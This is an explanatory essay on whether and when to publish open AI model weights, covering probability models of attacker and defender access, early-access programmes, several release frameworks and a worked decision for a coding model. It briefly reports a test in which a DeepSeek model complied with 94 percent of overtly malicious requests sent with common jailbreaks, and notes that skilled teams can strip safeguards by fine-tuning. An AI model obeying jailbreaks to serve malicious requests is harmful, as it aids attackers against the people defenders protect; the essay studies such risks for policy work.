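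### What a release adds for each group

Commey replaces the single estimate of marginal risk with a separate one for each group of people who might use the model. A group that can't get the model may find a substitute, such as a competitor's open weights, stolen weights, a distilled copy or resold access to an API. Commey assumes that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one each week, however long it has been looking. If the rate is L per year, the average wait is 1/L years, and the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−L × t).

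Publishing the weights raises the group's chance of having the capability to 100 percent. Compared with withholding them, release therefore adds this much to the group's expected capability at time t:

q × e^(−L × t)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. If a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, L is the sum of their rates.

The table gives three cases, each measured one year after release. The first uses Commey's baseline values, and the other two are examples from the same paper.

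| Case | Attackers (L, q) | Defenders (L, q) | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.95, 1.10 | 0.70, 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 0.2, 1 | 1.5, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| The model is far more useful for attack | 2, 5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

People who favour open release often argue that well-funded attackers will get the capability anyway, so withholding a model mainly hurts small defenders. The baseline case barely fits that argument. In the second case, release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders, which could happen if most defenders already had access through a vetting programme that kept attackers out. In the third case, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release because the model is so much more useful to them.

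Casual attackers would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't steal weights or distil a closed model, so their L is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full benefit. Safeguards can therefore be worth including even if a skilled person can remove them. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 percent of casual misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders. These figures are illustrative, and the first may be too high because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone to download.

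The formula also shows how the problem of small increments arises. If each of the other three developers would publish at a rate of one per year, attackers' L is 3, and a release with q = 1 adds only 0.22 at six months. If all four held back and attackers had no other route, L would be zero and a release by any one of them would add 1. A developer that treats L as fixed overlooks that it depends partly on what developers like itself decide.

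At the other extreme, a hostile state may already have an equally good model. Withholding the weights then deprives defenders of them without limiting what that state can do. Commey concludes that withholding is justified in this case only if the casual misuse and permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

### How likely early access is to work

A developer can give selected defenders the model first and publish the weights later. For this to give defenders a real head start, they have to put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of m per year. The chance that they deploy at around time t is proportional to m × e^(−m × t), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−L × t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over an early-access period of T years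 gives the chance of success:

m/(m + L) × (1 − e^(−(m + L) × T))

UK AISI puts the lag of open-weight models in hacking at four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of this chance. If attackers need four months on average to find a substitute, L is 3. Commey's baseline value for m is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. With half a year of early access, defenders have about a 43 percent chance of deploying in time.

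| Average time defenders need | Early-access period | Chance of deploying in time, with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 4.8 months | 1 year | 45% |
| 2.4 months | 6 months | 61% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 12% |

Doubling the speed of deployment adds 18 percentage points, while doubling the early-access period from six months to a year adds only two, because attackers will probably have found a substitute by then. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do more good by paying engineers to write and install fixes than by waiting longer. Early access is much less promising for organisations that need years to act. Commey gives a similar example with m = 0.5 and L = 4, where a year of early access succeeds 11 percent of the time and an unlimited period would do little better.

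Treating a four-month lag as L = 3 is an assumption, and Commey warns that the lag and L are different quantities. Some attackers may get resold access to a closed model long before a comparable open one comes out, while others may lack the hardware to run the open one. Assuming a constant weekly chance is also doubtful. It implies a 22 percent chance that attackers find a substitute within a month. If attackers always needed exactly four months, defenders would have a 57 percent chance of deploying in time instead of 43 percent.

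A patch that misses this deadline, arriving after attackers have a substitute, still blocks later attacks. The formula measures only the chance that one typical defender gets an exclusive head start, and an early-access programme that reaches few organisations may leave most people unprotected even if all its members deploy in time.

### Which release policy comes out best

Commey also compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Later effects count for less, and a separate one-time penalty represents the losses from being unable to recall a model. At the baseline values, the best policy is early access for 1.72 years followed by open weights with safeguards. Publishing those weights immediately is a close second. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit.

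The baseline values are illustrative, so Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and then again with wider and narrower ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
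| Controlled access only | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was the best policy in only 7.7 percent of settings, less than a quarter of its share with the wide ranges, although the formulas stayed the same. These percentages are shares of the settings Commey chose to test, so 44 percent is not the probability that safeguarded release is right. They show that plausible disagreements about the inputs are enough to change the best policy.

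The choice depends heavily on the amount of casual misuse. Controlled access came out best in 2.5 percent of the settings in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2 percent of those in the highest. How quickly attackers find substitutes made less difference, though it gets much of the attention in public arguments about withholding. From the lowest quarter for speed to the highest, the share of settings favoring controlled access fell from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. The size of the benefits from release had a larger effect than speed, lowering that share from 31.5 to 6.5 percent.

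Several omissions could change these results:

- Commey treats attackers' and defenders' searches for substitutes as independent. A competitor's open release gives both groups a substitute on the same day, so if that is their main route, neither has much of an advantage in speed.
- The main comparison lets everyone use published weights at once. A group without enough chips has to wait or pay a host. When Commey added such delays to the baseline case, immediate release beat early access only if defenders could start using the weights sooner than attackers.
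- Early-access partners never leak the model, and their fixes always work.
- The developer has already trained the model, so a rule requiring release can't discourage the training.

Nobody has measured the most important inputs, which include how long different attackers and defenders take to find a substitute and how much harm comes from people who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Commey suggests that developers estimate these for each group before claiming that withholding a model gains time or that releasing it helps defenders. This seems a better use of the formulas than looking for a policy that is best in every case.

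### Rules that tie openness to risk

In the framework by Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers judge four things together. The deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will use the model. The threat source is who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with as much computing power as the developer. The enabling capability is the most a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, rather than what it does as released. Societal resilience is how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb.

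The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green-zone model with basic precautions, but should stage or restrict access to a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone one. Because the zone depends partly on resilience, the same model could move from yellow to green as defences improve, which a fixed limit on capability wouldn't allow.

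The framework covers more than Commey's formulas but gives no way to combine the four judgements into one number, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because security partners tested it before the public got the weights. But at the deployment speed assumed above, the two-week delay would give defenders only about a 9 percent chance of being ready.

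On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that ties release more directly to other companies' models. The levels below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | Capability | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Publication allowed |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight models, but below the global frontier | Analysis of unacceptable risks, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; staged release considered |
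| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show and record a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek compares models separately in each area of risk, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face strict conditions because of its hacking ability. Approval to offer a model through an API doesn't include approval to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). These rules are sensible, but L1 is weakened by its moving point of comparison, since a new model only slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 could qualify for L1 in that area.

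Other proposals would restrict who can get a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests that if a model is scientifically useful but too risky to release to everyone, developers could let only researchers with verified credentials download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. The sandbox is safer because downloaded weights can leak, as LLaMA's did.

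In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body, rather than the developer, assign each system to a tier for learning, exploration or frontier work. The body would consider the system's capability, autonomy, fields of use, and intended use and safety record, and choose the highest tier that any of these criteria required. Nobody could publish weights from the frontier tier. An independent body would be less tempted than a developer to choose a convenient tier. But the scheme can't remove weights that are already public, and a national body couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing new ones. If comparable models keep being released abroad, the frontier tier may mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

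AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that precautionary rules would discourage open models in particular. It argues for defences closer to the harm, such as fraud controls at banks and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. These defences work against every model, including those already published. But they are a weaker reason to release a new model immediately if the companies still need a year to put them in place. Thinking Machines takes a middle position, asking whether both the model and the surrounding defences are ready and then choosing the most open option the evidence supports.

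### Releases on a schedule

Most of these rules set out when a developer should hold back. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank memo, instead proposes a way to get more models released. American AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats such as distillation. Under the proposal, a company that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

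The memo argues that American open releases are too irregular for other companies to plan around, which helps Chinese models become the default. It also cites a 2025 CAISI test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. A more secure alternative would benefit businesses worried about someone hijacking their AI agents, but criminals could keep using the less secure model. The proposal would therefore do more for security-conscious users than to reduce deliberate misuse.

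Publishing older models on a schedule could keep the added risk low. If attackers' L is 3, they have only a 5 percent chance of still lacking a substitute a year after a closed model comes out. Defenders may also have found substitutes by then, so the main benefits would be price, security and a choice of supplier. According to the memo, though, a suitable model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away a company's valuable secrets, and few may meet all three conditions. A schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, who would have to be free to delay a release when a model fails.

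### A worked decision

Suppose a company has trained a large language model for coding. After harmful fine-tuning, the model is better at exploiting software flaws than any open-weight model but no better at biology. Training took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the network uses a new attention design. The company has to decide separately whether to release the weights, the architecture and the documentation. The inputs below are invented to show the method.

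To decide whether to release the weights, the company estimates how useful the model would be to each group and how fast each would find a substitute. It expects the model to be of little use to casual attackers because many lack the skill or hardware to use it well.

| Group | q | L | Added by release today | Added by release in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
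| Casual attackers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Small defenders | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Releasing the weights today would add 1.30 units of capability for the two groups of attackers and 1.00 for small defenders. Releasing them in six months would add about 0.46 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, because most skilled attackers would have found an alternative by then. If a unit of capability does as much harm in attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands, the later release looks better. But if it does over about a third more harm than it prevents, even the later release would do more harm than it prevents. The company would also have to weigh lower prices and privacy, which favour release, against being unable to recall the weights.

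On these numbers, a reasonable choice is to give the makers of browsers, operating systems and other widely used software six months of early access, help them write and install fixes, and then decide about publication. Small defenders outside the programme would have to wait or use a weaker model. The company should also say in advance what would change its plan. Waiting longer would achieve little if a competitor published an equally capable model in the second month, and publishing after six months would defeat the purpose of the delay if the early-access partners had fixed almost nothing by then.

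Whether to publish the architecture is a much easier decision. A criminal who read about the attention design would still need the data and 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training, so q is close to zero for nearly all attackers. Competitors could use the design to make their own models cheaper to run, as they did with DeepSeek's latent attention. The main downside of publishing it is therefore commercial, though it might also help a competitor build a stronger open-weight model later. If the company plans to release the weights, it will have to disclose the architecture by then. Disclosing it earlier lets hosts prepare their software, as they did for Kimi K3.

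The company should split up the documentation. It can publish its safety results, known weaknesses and a general account of the data straight away, since these help customers and outside testers but are of little use for rebuilding the model. It should be more careful with the recipe for the last stage of training, because others can apply it to existing open-weight models, as small groups did with parts of R1's recipe. If the new model's skill at exploiting software flaws comes from a similar recipe, publishing that recipe could undo much of the benefit of withholding the weights. The company could publish the recipe for general coding and keep the hacking-specific data and training tasks private.

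These answers would change for a specialised biology model that was cheap to train on public data. If the model were dangerous, withholding the weights but publishing a description as detailed as AlphaFold 3's might delay replication by only about six months. If it were safe, withholding the weights would mostly make other researchers pay to train their own version.
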